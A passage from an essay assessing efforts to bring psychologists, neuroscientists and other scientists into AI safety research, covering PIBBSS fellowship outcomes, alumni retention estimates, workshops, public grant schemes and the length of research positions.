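PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports more experienced fellows and more polished work, and six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. Many of that year's projects were in mathematics or machine learning. One fellow who had worked in biomedical research found that the features interpretability tools identify in language models don't occur independently of each other. He seems to have contributed his scientific training more than any particular finding from biology. The fellowship may therefore be better at bringing scientists into AI safety than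 at bringing in findings from their fields.

Some outside evidence suggests that people who complete such fellowships stay in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 31 from PIBBSS, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He found the alumni through LinkedIn, where people who have left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship. He also had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and describes the figure as directional. The figure doesn't show how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship. PIBBSS could estimate this better by following up with applicants it narrowly rejected.

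The supporter of using many theories shares most of PIBBSS's philosophy, but thinks it relies too much on analogies with distant subjects and neglects theories that apply to AI directly, such as control theory. One project in 2023 drew on research into army ants to predict what groups of AI systems might do. The analogy alone would be weak evidence, since ants and language models have little in common. But the fellow also ran experiments to look for unexpected abilities in groups of language models, and those results don't depend on any resemblance to ants. The criticism is stronger against projects that rely on analogy alone. It also applies less to the 2024 projects, and the organisers now want to restore some of the fellowship's earlier diversity.

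Workshops cost less than fellowships, but it is harder to tell what they achieve. *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016) describes two workshops that the ethicist Wendell Wallach helped run in 2016 at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Wallach noticed that social scientists and philosophers tended to exaggerate the difficulties of alignment, while computer scientists tended to play them down. He thought the first workshop's most valuable results would be hard to quantify. Its clearest product was a pilot project on the international governance of AI, which did not involve using psychology to test an alignment method.

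The 2026 workshop has a narrower subject, built around four questions about alignment for cognitive scientists. Its organisers, Voudouris and colleagues, planned two and a half hours of talks and a half-hour small-group discussion of which experiments would most advance the field. Half an hour is enough to collect ideas but hardly enough to design a study. They also planned to tell participants about funding from the UK AI Security Institute, which could help turn those ideas into experiments.

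Public grants could reduce the problem of service by paying psychologists for work that psychology journals don't value. In 2025, the institute announced the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million and invites proposals from several disciplines, including cognitive science. Governments also fund research that could make AI more capable. Judging by the National Science Foundation's workshop on NeuroAI, the same neuroscientists may be able to apply for either kind of money. A funder that cares mainly about safety should therefore ask applicants which alignment proposal their results would test.

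Funders must also decide how long to support people. Three months is long enough for a neuroscientist to finish a small project with a good mentor, but Russell's argument implies that becoming an expert in a second field takes years. Principles of Intelligence has advertised two-year positions with the Fields Institute in Toronto, though these are for research on the mathematical foundations of AI. Similar positions for psychologists and neuroscientists would give them time to learn enough machine learning to run their own experiments on AI systems.
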